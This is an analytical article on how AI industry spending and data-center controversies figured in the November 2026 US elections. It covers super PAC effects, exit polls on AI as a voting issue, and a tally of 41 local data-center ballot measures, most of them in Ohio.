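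A better test would compare vote shares, not just wins. For each race with AI money, a researcher could measure how far the Republican vote share fell since the previous election and subtract the average fall in similar races without it. The comparison races would need the same past party balance, the same mix of incumbents and newcomers, and similar total spending. If Republicans in the comparison races lost 8 points on average and Republicans backed by Leading the Future lost 9, the estimated effect of its support would be a loss of one point.

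Committees choose where to spend, and they may prefer candidates who are already in trouble or places where voters are already angry about AI. This makes it hard to tell how much their ads changed the vote. The best evidence would come from a committee that ran its ads in randomly chosen areas and compared the votes there with the votes elsewhere.

In Ohio, Husted lost to the former Democratic senator Sherrod Brown, who made data centers central to the campaign and accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to the companies that build them. Two populist committees also attacked Husted, while the crypto industry spent more than $64 million to help him. Husted had sponsored a bill to keep households from paying for data centers' grid upgrades, but it failed to pass. Any of these could have moved votes, and Republicans were also losing Senate seats in other states that year.

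Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, nearly twice Gage's total for all the AI super PACs. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and used the industry's support against her. AI money could have lost a candidate votes in a race like that, but the Democratic ads also tied data centers to electricity prices, corruption and Trump.

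### How many voters cared about AI

Two post-election findings seem to conflict on how much AI affected votes. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at a Newsweek event that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

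The difference probably comes from the questions. A voter can call five issues major factors, but can name only one as the most important. Someone who voted mainly because of prices might therefore count in both the 56 percent and the other 99 percent. A voter angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills could also reasonably name "the cost of living" as the most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority called data centers a top issue, which overstates the exit poll's finding if "top" means the main reason for a vote.

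Neither figure shows how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue. A Democrat who was always going to vote for Brown could truthfully call data centers a crucial factor. But when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### Data center votes in Republican areas

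Voters decided 41 local measures on data centers in ten states on November 3, and the side that wanted limits won 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centers and certain other developments. Bonatesta sorts the other 40 by what they would have done:

| Measures | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans, approved | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
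| Partial bans, approved | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratoriums, approved | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees, approved | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Non-binding statements against data centers, approved | 2 | Illinois |
| Non-binding statements in favor, rejected | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rezoning or other steps towards construction, rejected | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |

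More than half of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and nine of the 40 that opponents won had no legal force. The places that voted were also not typical, because a local measure usually needs an organized campaign or a disputed project to reach the ballot. Towns that welcome data centers or have never considered one would seldom hold a vote. The 40 victories are strong evidence that opponents win where they organize, but they can't show that 98 percent of American towns would vote the same way.

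These votes are still useful for judging the role of party, because ballot measures have no party labels. Many of the Ohio measures were in places that vote heavily Republican, such as Adams County, Urbana and Upper Sandusky. Voters there restricted data centers even though Trump had campaigned against such restrictions, writing in August that communities could reject data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the Newsweek event that the areas that passed restrictions showed little difference between Democrats and Republicans.

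A statewide poll from October supports this. In it, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). About 55 percent of Ohio's voters had chosen Trump in 2024. If the people polled resembled those voters, then even if everyone who had not voted for Trump favored the ban, 47 percent of Trump's voters must have favored it too. The real share was probably higher, since some of the others must have opposed it.

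People can oppose a data center without wanting safety rules for AI companies. Persily and Buchanan described concerns about electricity, water and surveillance, and people in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless". A Republican might object to a noisy building that raises electricity bills and still oppose federal regulation of the company's software. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they would oppose an AI data center in their own community, but this doesn't necessarily mean they want to ban data centers, since many people oppose having a prison or landfill nearby without wanting to abolish them everywhere.

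Members of Congress divide by party on data centers much more clearly than voters did in these places. Newsweek used their votes and public statements to score them from 1 for skeptics to 5 for boosters. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, though similar averages can hide disagreements within each party. Saunders had expected AI to divide politicians and donors within each party, while ordinary voters followed their parties. On data centers, the local votes and the scores suggest nearly the reverse.

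Precinct results would be a better test of whether party affected support for a ban. If support was about the same in a town's most Republican precincts as in its most Democratic ones, party had little to do with it. Town-wide results cannot show this, because Democrats in a Republican town might have cast many of the votes for a ban, although they could not have formed a majority by themselves in a place as Republican as Adams County. In December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, will decide three more measures, in states that Trump won easily.
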